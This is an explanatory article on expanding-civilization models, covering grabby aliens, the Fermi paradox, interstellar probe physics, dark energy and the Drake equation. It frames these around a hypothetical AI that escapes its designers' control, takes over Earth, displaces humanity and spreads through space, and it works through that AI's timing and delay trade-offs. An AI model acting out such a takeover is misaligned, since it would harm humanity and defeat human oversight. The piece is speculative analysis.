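# When an expanding AI would meet other civilizations: grabby aliens, the Fermi paradox and intergalactic expansion

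## Expanding civilizations and the three waiting times

An expanding civilization spreads in all directions from its place of origin until something stops it. Nobody has observed one, but over roughly the past decade a few physicists, economists and philosophers have built models that estimate how many there are, how far apart they begin and how long they take to meet. The models draw on the expansion of the universe, the history of life on Earth and the fact that we see no sign of other civilizations.

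The same models apply to an AI that takes control of Earth, displaces humanity and sends machines to other stars and then to other galaxies. They can be used to estimate when, if ever, it would meet another civilization.

### Why an AI counts as a civilization

The mathematics is the same whether or not the expander is alive. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) described a species that has reached the limits of technology and sends out probes in every direction. The probes collect thin gas as they travel and copy themselves at set intervals, so they don't become sparser as the sphere grows. Occasionally they also build a second type of probe that slows down, multiplies and takes over nearby matter. No living thing has to make the trip, and Olson thinks the goal is unlikely to be settling Earth-like planets with improved humans. He calls the expansion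 aggressive when the frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of the individual craft, unlike the slow diffusion caused by population pressure.

A civilization could begin expanding for several reasons. Once it has no technology left to invent, it can grow more capable only by commanding more matter and energy. It also has a reason to hurry, because the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps putting more matter permanently out of reach. The last item on Olson's list is an accident, in which someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and without adequate safeguards. The AI then has no reason to stop at the edge of its home planet, solar system or galaxy.

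An AI may destroy the civilization that built it and still go on to expand, so a planet can produce an expanding civilization even if the species that evolved there dies out. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, explicitly accounts for this in the transition fraction, q, which is the share of civilizations at humanity's present stage that go on to expand, either themselves or through a successor. Cook finds it plausible that q is large, since matter and energy are useful for almost any aim, and expects AI systems and expanding civilizations to share many goals for that reason.

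The economist Robin Hanson, with Martin and colleagues (2021), argues from history instead in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Species, cultures and organizations have tended to move into empty territory whenever they could, and selection has favored the ones that did, whatever the individual colonists wanted. (They call an expanding civilization "grabby" if it also visibly changes the space it holds, lets no new rival arise there and does not die out unless displaced.) The argument from history depends on variety and competition among the colonists. A single AI in firm control of a planet might not provide either, at least at first, and the case for its expansion would then depend more on Cook's point about matter and energy. Olson grants that most advanced civilizations may stay home. Neither argument has to hold for every AI, because the few civilizations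 that do expand end up holding nearly everything.

Whether the expander is a machine could still affect how the expansion looks from far away. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that autonomous machine industry could spread without the galaxy-wide energy harvesting that astronomers know how to look for. If machine expansion does take this quiet form, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

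### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of other civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was but published nothing on the subject. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, argued in detail that there are no other intelligent beings in our galaxy. If there were, some would by now have achieved space travel and colonized the galaxy, much as people colonized the Earth, and they would be here.

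The argument depends on colonization taking little time. Gizmodo gives the figures the astrophysicist Hart used: ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in 650,000 years if no time were lost building new ones. If each colony took a while to establish itself before launching the next wave, the crossing would take about two million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so even slow colonists have had plenty of time.

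In 1980 the cosmologist Frank Tipler replaced the humanoid settlers in Hart's argument with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. Ornstein (1982) explains in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, one of the published replies, that using machines avoids both the cost of supporting travelers and their fragility. Centauri Dreams (2026), a site on interstellar flight, quotes Tipler's argument that a civilization has to build only enough probes to be sure that at least one copies itself in another solar system, after which exploring the galaxy costs it nothing. Tipler allowed 300 million years for the probes to explore the galaxy, far longer than Hart but still a small part of the galaxy's age. He also assumed that the probes would have roughly human-level intelligence, so the expander in his argument was already artificial.

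Critics, including Carl Sagan, attacked the argument. Olson describes the original objection as being about a probe that copies itself forever and consumes everything it finds, which would defeat its builders' purposes. Olson answers that this counts against badly written instructions, or instructions too easily corrupted in copying, but not against self-copying machines in general. Designers could write better instructions, and Olson sees no fundamental barrier to protecting them from random mutation. The objection is even weaker when the expansion is accidental, because it relies on the designers' good sense, which has already failed if an AI has escaped their control.

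Hart and Tipler were writing about the Milky Way, but the astronomer David Kipping has extended their reasoning to the whole universe, Universe Today reports. If probes can cross our galaxy in 300,000 to 20 million years, they can go on to others. Kipping's model of "artificial infections" covers probes and any other means of spreading, and has only three parameters: how often intelligent life emerges, how fast the infection travels and when the calculation starts.

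The models use one piece of evidence from this debate, the Fermi observation that we see no sign of other civilizations and are not inside the territory of one. The second part is more secure, because a civilization might hide or be too faint for present telescopes, but it is harder to imagine living inside one without noticing. Cook therefore runs the calculations twice, once assuming that no light from an expanding civilization has reached us, and once assuming only that we do not live inside one. Cook leans toward the first assumption, partly because a survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight.

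### Distance and time in an expanding universe

Calculating waiting times from these ideas is difficult because the space between civilizations expands while they cross it. Cosmologists handle this by using a different unit, comoving distance. If two towns sit on a sheet of squared rubber and the sheet stretches, the road between them gets longer in kilometers but still crosses the same number of squares. Comoving distance corresponds to the number of squares, with each square measured at its present size, so comoving and ordinary distance are equal today.

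Conformal time does the same for durations. It is the time measured by a clock that ticks each time a ray of light crosses one square. As the squares grow, light takes longer to cross each one, so the ticks get further apart in ordinary time. If a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to today, a short interval dt of ordinary time corresponds to dt/a(t) of conformal time.

For most of their analysis, Hanson and colleagues assume that a(t) grows as t^(2/3), so ordinary time grows as the cube of conformal time. A wait equal to a tenth of all the conformal time so far would then last 13.8 × (1.1³ − 1), or about 4.6 billion years. They regard this assumption as conservative because the closest single power law for the first 20 billion years has an exponent near 0.9, since the expansion has recently been speeding up.

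The frontier speed v is the average speed of a civilization's border relative to nearby galaxies, including stops. An object coasting through an expanding universe gradually slows down relative to the galaxies around it, but a frontier does not, because colonists stop, gather resources and launch again from matter that is locally at rest. Hanson and colleagues compare the frontier to an airplane, whose engine sets its speed relative to the surrounding air. Because v stays constant in comoving distance per unit of conformal time, the expanding universe can be treated as static, and the results converted back into years at the end.

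### Seeing, meeting and arrival

Suppose the universe is static and a second civilization is 2.4 billion light-years (Gly) from Earth. Both civilizations begin expanding today at 0.6 of the speed of light. There are three different waits to calculate.

The seeing time is when the other civilization's light reaches us. Light from the start of its expansion takes 2.4 billion years (Gyr) to reach Earth, but an observer on our own expanding frontier would see it after 1.5 Gyr. The meeting time is when the two frontiers touch. Each must cover half the distance, 1.2 billion light-years, which takes 2.0 Gyr. The arrival time is when the other frontier would reach Earth if nothing stopped it, which takes 4.0 Gyr.

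An earlier start by the other side shortens every wait, though not by equal amounts. With d for the distance in Gly and v as a fraction of the speed of light:

| Event | Wait if both start today | In the example | If the other started 1 Gyr ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its light reaches our frontier | d / (1 + v) | 1.5 Gyr | 0.9 Gyr |
| Its light reaches Earth | d | 2.4 Gyr | 1.4 Gyr |
| The frontiers touch | d / 2v | 2.0 Gyr | 1.5 Gyr |
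| Its frontier would reach Earth | d / v | 4.0 Gyr | 3.0 Gyr |

Hanson and colleagues compute the meeting time as the midpoint between the start of our expansion and the other civilization's arrival at Earth. If both civilizations start expanding at the same time and move faster than half the speed of light, their frontiers meet before the other civilization is visible from Earth. If nothing ever expands from Earth, there is no meeting time, only a date when the other civilization becomes visible and a later date when it arrives.

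Published estimates differ partly because they measure different waiting times. The best-known figure, the 200 million to 2 billion years of Hanson and colleagues, is a meeting time, assuming that something from Earth does expand. Their separate "time until see" refers to the view from the moving frontier. Cook's median of about 1.5 billion years falls within the same range, but it is the time until expanding civilizations become visible to observers on Earth, in one illustrative world that Cook describes in detail.

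### What goes into an estimate

The worked example took the distance d and the frontier speed v as given, but both are unknown. Frontier speed depends on what probes can do and on how long a colony needs before it launches the next wave. Distance depends on the appearance rate, which is the number of expanding civilizations that begin per unit of comoving volume per unit of time. This rate has changed over cosmic history, since planets have to form and life has to evolve before anyone can expand. If civilizations are scattered at random, their typical spacing is proportional to the inverse cube root of their density, so making them eight times rarer only doubles the distance to the nearest one and, at a fixed speed, the time until meeting it. Halving the speed at a fixed density also doubles that time.

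We see no expanding civilizations in the sky, which limits the plausible combinations of expansion speed and appearance rate. Common but slow expanders should appear as large altered regions in our sky. Very fast ones might not, because their frontiers follow close behind their light. In the example above, the light reaches Earth 1.6 Gyr ahead of the frontier. At 99% of the speed of light, the gap would shrink to about 24 million years, leaving little time for anyone to see them coming.

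Every estimate also needs a rule for reasoning from our own existence, because we know of only one civilization, our own, and could not have observed its absence. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date, 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, and use it to set the appearance rate. Before they account for our seeing no other civilizations, this makes the meeting time independent of expansion speed, because slower expansion implies closer neighbors. Cook applies several rules to the same physics and starting guesses. The self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses with more observers like us, makes it almost certain that many grabby civilizations lie in the region light from Earth can still reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, which favors hypotheses on which we are typical, Cook is about 85% confident that there are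 none in that region.

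## How far and how fast an expanding AI could travel

The waiting times above depend on the frontier speed v, and the worked example used an assumed value of 0.6 of the speed of light. Nobody has built a craft that comes close to this speed. The fullest attempt to estimate what is possible is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg looked for designs that known physics allows and that later engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that someone can perform.

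In their paper, humanity does the launching, though they doubt that a whole society would ever concentrate on one goal to this extent. An AI in sole control of a planet might not have that difficulty, and the rest of the design does not depend on who is in charge.

### A launch from one solar system

The payload is a self-copying machine that lands on an asteroid or planet at its destination and builds whatever the project needs next. Armstrong and Sandberg set its mass at 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their figure is a guess between two extremes. A self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 from very cautious assumptions had a 500-ton payload, while a molecular assembler that has been proposed but never built would weigh far less than a bacterium. An acorn is closer in mass, at one gram, and builds a tree that makes more acorns. Stored at the density of DNA,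 the blueprints and the AI would take up a few grams at most.

Slowing down at the destination is harder than setting off. A launcher at home can supply the speed, but the probe has to carry its own brakes, and each kilogram of braking fuel needs more fuel to slow it down. If β is the speed to lose and e is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light, the mass at launch is

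launch mass = payload × exp(artanh(β) / e)

For a fusion rocket, e is about 0.084. To stop from 80% of light speed, the rocket needs a starting mass roughly 450,000 times its payload, or 13.6 tons for a 30-gram payload. Stopping the same payload from 99% would take more than a billion tons. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type of engine to one speed, with nuclear fission at 50% of light speed, fusion at 80% and antimatter at 99%. A fourth probe, with almost no rocket, leaves at 99% for the most distant galaxies and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down.

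Dust can also destroy a probe. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, which they assume is the most a probe can survive. They also assume the probe is packed into a cross-section of one square centimeter for the voyage. If the path has length d, the cross-section is A and each unit of volume contains ρ dangerous grains, the expected number of fatal hits is dAρ and the probe's chance of surviving is exp(−dAρ). Over the longest journey about one probe in 31 survives, so they send 40 to each galaxy. Only larger grains can destroy slower probes, and these are rarer, so two probes per galaxy are enough.

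Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting the energy from the Sun by taking Mercury apart and turning about half of it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors. The work begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, and a tenth of that power goes to throwing rock into space, where it takes five years to become more collectors. Because each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, taking the planet apart takes just over 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

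The swarm then powers magnetic launchers that convert half of the energy they receive into kinetic energy. The last column of the table shows how long the launch would use the swarm's whole output.

| Braking | Launch speed | Launch mass | Probes per galaxy | Farthest galaxy | Galaxies reached | Time to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 2 | 4.0 Gly | 116 million | 30 minutes |
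| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tons | 2 | 7.6 Gly | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 Gly | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| Expansion of space | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 13.3 Gly | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the title refer to the fusion design, which needs the most energy. With a 500-ton payload instead of a 30-gram one, the launches would use between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still very short compared with a journey of billions of years. A civilization that wanted its sunlight for other things could spread the launches over a million years and use about 1% of the swarm's output at most.

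Each arriving probe repeats the process. It builds a swarm around one star and sends smaller, slower craft to the others in its galaxy, so two or three generations of machines reach nearly every star. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan sends a probe directly from home to every galaxy, since a distant galaxy takes longer to reach than a near one but little more energy. In most earlier accounts of space colonization, settlers instead move from each star to the next.

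### Probe speed and frontier speed

The frontier advances more slowly than the launch speed of its probes, for two reasons. One is that a coasting probe loses momentum as the universe expands. With the cosmological values that Armstrong and Sandberg use, a probe launched at 80% of light speed slows to 56% after 10 Gyr, relative to the galaxies around it. Slightly newer values give 58%. Very fast probes lose much less speed, and one launched at 99.9% would still be moving at 99.6% after the same time.

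A probe can regain its speed by stopping to relaunch, and it doesn't have to do so often. If it stops every 300 million years, it slows only from 80% to about 79.4% of the speed of light between stops. Galaxies are far closer together than the distance it travels in that time, so it has plenty of places to refuel.

But stops take time, which is the other reason for the difference. If a probe moves at speed u, covers a distance L between stops and waits for a time T at each, the frontier advances at

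v = u / (1 + uT / L)

If colonists travel at 80% of light speed in hops of 10 million light-years, stopping for a thousand years between hops barely slows the frontier. A million-year stop lowers its average speed to 74% of light speed, and a 10-million-year stop lowers it to 44%. With hops of 240 million light-years, a 10-million-year stop lowers it only to 77%.

So v stays close to the speed of the probes as long as colonists relaunch quickly or travel a long way between stops. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, expects this because galaxies typically lie millions of light-years apart, so craft would spend far longer coasting than accelerating, braking or preparing to leave. The Mercury calculation supports this, because a colony that needs only decades to build its launcher makes a very short stop. None of this shows that probes can reach 80% or 99% of the speed of light. Hanson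 and colleagues instead estimate the expansion speed by asking which values are consistent with our seeing no other civilizations.

A civilization slower than about 0.2% of the speed of light, the Milky Way's escape velocity from Earth's position, may never leave the galaxy. Ord calculates that below about 2%, its reach would depend heavily on which galaxies are nearby. Above that, the matter within reach is much the same in every direction, so an expanding sphere is a fair description.

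### The affectable universe

A civilization that moves its frontier at speed v from time t₀ until time t covers a comoving distance of

d = ∫ v / a(t′) dt′, taken from t₀ to t

Olson (2018) uses the same integral in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* to find the volume a civilization fills. Dividing by a(t) turns ordinary distance into comoving distance.

A frontier that leaves Earth now and keeps expanding at 80% of light speed will cover 5.9 Gly of comoving distance in 10 Gyr, if Ord's cosmological values are right. Light leaving now will cover 7.4 Gly in that time, and the frontier will cover 0.8 of that distance. The universe will by then be 1.88 times its present size. Without cosmic expansion, the frontier would cover 8 Gly. The other rows below are calculated the same way, and the last column shows how far a probe gets if it leaves at 80% of light speed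 and never speeds up again.

| Time after launch | Size of the universe (today = 1) | Frontier held at 80% | Probe coasting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gyr | 1.07 | 0.8 Gly | 0.8 Gly |
| 5 Gyr | 1.39 | 3.4 Gly | 3.2 Gly |
| 10 Gyr | 1.88 | 5.9 Gly | 5.2 Gly |
| 20 Gyr | 3.4 | 9.1 Gly | 7.1 Gly |
| 30 Gyr | 6.0 | 10.9 Gly | 7.8 Gly |
| No time limit | no limit | 13.2 Gly | 8.1 Gly |

Stopping to re-accelerate makes little difference to how far probes get in the first few billion years, so it would have little effect on a meeting one or two billion years from now. Over the whole journey, it extends their reach from 8.1 to 13.2 Gly, giving the AI a little over four times the volume.

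The distances level off because the expansion is accelerating. In the standard cosmological model, cosmic distances will eventually double about every 12 Gyr. Each doubling halves the comoving distance a craft covers in a year, so the total never passes a fixed limit. For light leaving Earth now, the limit is 16.5 Gly. Ord calls the region within this limit the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are lower partly because they include only bright galaxies. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit.

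A civilization whose frontier advances at a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach that same fraction of 16.5 billion light-years. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, one expanding at 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one expanding at nearly light speed.

Two civilizations that start today and both expand at 80% of light speed can meet only if they begin less than 26.4 Gly apart, which is twice the 13.2 Gly that either could cover alone. If they begin farther apart, their frontiers move toward each other forever without touching. Some of the territory within reach may already be taken, so all of these volumes are upper bounds.

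Travel between groups of galaxies will eventually become impossible. The Milky Way and 54 other galaxies will stay within reach of each other because gravity holds them together as the Local Group. Everything else is receding, and Ord calculates that in about 150 Gyr not even light will be able to reach the neighboring group. Earlier simulations put this at between 100 and 175 Gyr. A civilization limited to 2% of light speed would be confined to its own group sooner, after about 80 Gyr. At any constant speed, a civilization would reach half of the galaxies available to it within 30 Gyr and 99% within 100 Gyr.

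### What a late start costs

Each year the affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume, or roughly three galaxies. An AI that spent 500 years preparing would lose about 1,500 galaxies out of 20 billion, or one in 13 million. Its frontier, moving at 80% of light speed, would also be 400 light-years behind where it would otherwise have been, a trivial delay in a wait of hundreds of millions of years. The AI would lose 0.02% of the galaxies if it delayed a million years, and 2% if it delayed 100 million.

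Ord concludes that a civilization should accept a long delay if it makes success even slightly more likely or the craft even slightly faster. His comparison leaves out rivals. A rival that starts earlier takes territory that both could have reached, so a delay loses more territory when rivals are nearby. But if they are hundreds of millions of light-years away, the extra loss from a few centuries' delay is tiny. Such a delay would matter only if rivals were launching from the same solar system or a neighboring one.

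A civilization that sets out billions of years earlier can reach a much larger volume, because it has more time and starts when galaxies are closer together. With Armstrong and Sandberg's cosmological values, a civilization that set out 5 Gyr ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume open to one leaving Earth today at the same speed. One that sets out 10 Gyr from now will be able to reach only 15% of today's volume.

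Armstrong and Sandberg also ran their equations backward to count the galaxies from which a probe could have reached the Milky Way by now. A probe that left 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies. One that left 5 billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have come from any of 388 million. These counts matter to their paper because an explanation for an empty Milky Way has to cover all those galaxies as well as our own.

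### Objections to the journey

Armstrong and Sandberg take dust more seriously than any other objection. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains, so a small error in the density has a very large effect. If there were ten times as many large grains as they assume, the longest journey would need about 700 trillion probes instead of 31. They think this would make it difficult to reach anything outside the Local Group.

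Their formula suggests that dust is less of an obstacle for nearer targets. With ten times the dust, 31 probes would still get one through across a tenth of the distance, about 1.3 Gly, which is far outside the Local Group. A civilization could cross a dustier universe in shorter stages, fly slower, or add the shielding their design lacks. Dust is much thicker inside galaxies, and they concede that probes may first have to travel to staging points roughly ten thousand light-years outside the Milky Way.

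Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency as the other weak point. Their fission rocket gets 90% of the energy theoretically available from its fuel, against a little over 50% for reactor designs of their time. At 50%, by their equation, the probe that stops from half the speed of light would weigh about 3,500 tons rather than 31, and launching it would take about two days of the swarm's output instead of half an hour. The plan would still work, but the higher speeds would soon become impossible if efficiency fell further. Magnetic sails, which brake against a galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid the fuel problem, but they leave them out to be conservative.

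A probe's reliability is harder to calculate. Nobody has made a machine that works after a million years, and Ord thinks that surviving the trip would take very impressive engineering. Engineers could build craft that resist damage, let them repair themselves and send many at once. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a probe which can lie inert on the way to another star can probably lie inert for longer. This is plausible for stored data and solid parts, but slow damage that does no harm in a thousand years may disable a probe in a hundred million.

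Short stages also reduce losses from probe failure. If each probe had a 1% chance of failing in every million years of flight, 88% would survive a hop of 10 million light-years at 80% of light speed, which takes 12.5 million years. About one in 23,000 would survive a flight of a billion years. If the machines can rebuild themselves at each stop, only the length of a single stage matters.

Shorter stages mean more generations, though, and instructions or goals could change each time a copy is made. Crossing 13 Gly in hops of 10 million light-years would take more than a thousand generations, compared with two or three in the direct plan. Ord points out that a civilization whose aims drift far enough has arguably been replaced by another one. This may not affect the timing of an encounter, since colonists can keep expanding after their goals change, but a change that made most of them stop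 would.

One objection is that settlement would be slow or patchy. An early model, cited by Armstrong and Sandberg, has settlers taking between 50 million and a billion years to spread through the disk of a galaxy. If they spent a billion years in each galaxy before traveling 10 million light-years to the next, the frontier would advance at only about 1% of light speed, however fast their ships were. The reply is that colonists don't need to fill a galaxy before leaving it. One star can power launches to every reachable galaxy, so even a civilization that spreads slowly within its own galaxy could expand quickly between galaxies.

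How patchy the expansion is depends on motives. Olson argues that a civilization that has filled a galaxy has already shown that it can cross interstellar space and wants distant resources, so it would need a powerful new reason to stop at the galaxy's edge. Even if it did stop, expansion would resume if the inhabitants of any one of its 100 billion solar systems had a mild wish to continue. Olson assumes that about a tenth of such civilizations continue, and says that the conclusions would need revising if the share were nearer one in a thousand. The argument covers only civilizations that have already filled a galaxy, so an AI that wanted only one solar system would count among those that do not expand at all. If an expanding civilization launches many probes from each colony, gaps remain only where every probe fails, and the frontier passes around them.

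### If dark energy is changing

The 16.5 Gly limit depends on dark energy, the unknown component of the universe that drives its accelerating expansion. Physicists describe dark energy with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model treats dark energy as constant, which means w = −1. According to Ord, if w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the reachable region is still finite. If w stays above −1/3, the acceleration ends and the limit disappears, so a civilization could reach any galaxy given enough time.

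This is now an open question because of DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. Its March 2025 results, based on nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, fit a changing dark energy better than a constant one. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, puts the preference at 2.3 standard deviations for DESI alone, 3.1 with measurements of the leftover radiation from the Big Bang, and between 2.8 and 4.2 when supernovae are added. Physicists normally require five to claim a discovery.

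*DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) gives a best fit in which w is about −0.7 today and rises by about 1 each time the universe grows by its present size. If that formula holds in the future, w passes −1/3 in about 5 Gyr, and dark energy then fades away. Light leaving Earth today would pass the supposed 16.5 Gly limit roughly 30 Gyr from now and keep going. In its first 10 Gyr, it would cover about 7.6 Gly, compared with 7.4 Gly if dark energy were constant. Changing dark energy could therefore make the reachable volume unlimited, but it would hardly change the date of any meeting due in the next few billion years.

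Extending the formula into the future is speculative, because it is a convenient fit to DESI's measurements of the past and no theory behind it predicts what w will do later. Models with more physics can predict different futures. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one specific model, they get a 93.8% preference for a future change that may end in the collapse of the universe. A collapse would bring galaxies back together and make them easier to reach, but it would also eventually end all travel.

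The evidence has since moved in both directions. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) describes a later result that shifted part of the evidence back toward constant dark energy. A catalog of almost 3,000 supernovae then pointed the other way, according to Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026). *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) finds that the suggestion that the expansion has already stopped accelerating is fragile, because DESI has too few measurements of the nearby universe to settle it. The case for changing dark energy is stronger, and the shortage of nearby measurements doesn't explain it away once supernovae are included.

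Ord notes that if the limit did disappear and the universe is infinite, a civilization would eventually run into others however rarely they arise, provided that the chance is not zero. But the wait could be so long that most matter would have decayed before anyone arrived. DESI's full five-year analysis, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, is due in 2027.

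## How often civilizations arise, and when

Limits on travel restrict which civilizations an AI from Earth could ever meet. Whether any exist within those limits depends on the appearance rate, the least certain number in the subject. Estimates of it differ by dozens of powers of ten. The history of life on Earth gives researchers better evidence about how the rate changes over time, though biologists dispute how to interpret it.

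### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake estimated the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, N, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The product of the first six factors in the Drake equation is the rate at which detectable civilizations appear in the galaxy. Multiplying that rate by L, the number of years each one stays detectable, gives the number present at any time. Models of when civilizations meet leave out L, because an expanding civilization lasts until something displaces it, and use the transition fraction q to count only the civilizations that expand.

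| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of habitable planets on which life begins | Practically 0 to 1 |
| fi | Share of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
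| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The ranges come from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). Most people who use the equation instead choose one best guess for each factor, although only three of the seven factors can be observed (Spahn and Teufl, 2026, *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*). Published estimates run from 0.0003 to 100 million civilizations, and 64% of those estimates are above 100. If we should expect 100, the chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty is e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44, and the lack of any sign of other civilizations is baffling.

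Sandberg and colleagues use a made-up example to show the flaw in this reasoning. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilization, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that predicts 100 civilizations. But when they repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range and multiplied the results, the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time. A few low factors are enough to cause this. If three of the nine are 0.01 and the rest are 0.1, the expected number drops from 100 to 0.1.

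### The chance that we are alone

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues treated every power of ten within a factor's range as equally likely, except for fl, the share of habitable planets on which life begins. They model the origin of life as a chance event with a rate λ per unit of volume and time, so that

fl = 1 − exp(−λVt)

where V is the volume of suitable chemicals on a planet and t is the time available. They put the uncertainty in t at about three powers of ten. The uncertainty in V is at least twenty, since the chemistry might work only in thin films or in rare pockets where the ingredients are concentrated.

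"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats λ, the rate at which life arises, as even more uncertain. A protein chain that tried shapes at random would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected chains that do. Before evolution began, the chemistry of life would have needed help from some other process, and nobody knows whether one exists. The paper therefore gives λVt, the expected number of origins of life per planet, a bell curve over powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. It sets the median at one origin per planet, which favors life and makes the paper's argument harder to support.

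With these ranges, the mean of N is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32, because the possibilities with the most civilizations dominate the average. There is a 52% chance that N is below one, in which case we should expect to be alone in the galaxy, and a 38% chance that N is below 10^(−10), in which case we should expect to be alone in the observable universe. To rely less on their own judgment, they also picked each factor at random from the values other researchers had published. This gave a 30% chance for the galaxy and 10% for the observable universe.

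These odds don't take into account searches for other civilizations. Radio searches hardly change them, raising the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 57%. Spahn and Teufl get a similar result from a model in which planets move at random between four stages, from no life to a space age. Humans have been able to listen for signals for only about 65 years, and the model assumes that signals fade out within hundreds of light-years. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance that we would have heard something by now is under 42%. It is under 6% if other planets take as long as Earth did to reach a space age.

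The lack of any settlement in our part of the galaxy is much stronger evidence, since settlers would have had plenty of time to arrive. Sandberg and colleagues take this into account and put the chance that we are alone at 99.6% for the galaxy and 85% for the observable universe.

An AI from Earth could expect to meet others beyond the Milky Way if civilizations are too rare for a second one to be likely in our galaxy but common enough for one to be likely elsewhere in the observable universe. By subtraction, the probability of this is 14% before accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilizations, and almost 15% after the strongest version of that update. The update rules out galaxies with many civilizations and shifts nearly all of their probability to the case where we are alone in the observable universe.

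The empty sky also bears weakly on q. Updating on it lowers their median for the share of planets with life by a factor of up to 10^37, but lowers their median for L, the time a civilization lasts, by a factor of two at most. Scientists know so little about how life begins that a very low share of planets with life can explain the empty sky. The empty sky is therefore only weak evidence that civilizations at our stage usually destroy themselves or cannot travel. That would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty in the earlier steps to less than about seven powers of ten.

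### Does life start easily?

Almost all of the chance of being alone comes from fl, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. If fl were 1 and the other six ranges stayed the same, the chance that N is below one would be about 10%. N would be at least 10^(−5), which is still enough to expect other civilizations in the observable universe.

The choice of a bell curve matters less than its width. Sandberg and colleagues raised the median by ten powers of ten and found little change, because the lower half of the curve extends far beyond that. Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) proposes a different but also very broad starting distribution, based on general limits on how improbable anything can be. That distribution gives only a 15% chance that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe. Predicting confidently that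 other civilizations exist requires evidence that life starts easily.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) compares fast and slow origins of life based on when life appeared on Earth. Its early appearance suggests that life starts readily. But if intelligence takes about 4 billion years to evolve, only planets where life started early would produce observers, and the comparison allows for this selection effect. Fossil microbes from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3 to 1 for a fast origin, and carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 9 to 1. A recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence.

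Odds of 13 to 1 would remove most of the probability that Sandberg and colleagues give to a nearly lifeless universe, but only for planets like the early Earth, which Kipping acknowledges may be rare. Sandberg and colleagues also define fl as the share of planets with life capable of evolving further, which is a harder condition to meet than having life at all. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) repeats the older caution that an early start on one planet does not, in general, show how often life arises, and cites an analysis in which the answer depends mostly on prior beliefs.

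### Counting ourselves

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that Sandberg and colleagues ignore the one civilization we know about. The Drake equation covers humanity, so a theory has to make our existence reasonably likely. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They reject any theory in which n is below 0.051, because that chance is then below 5%.

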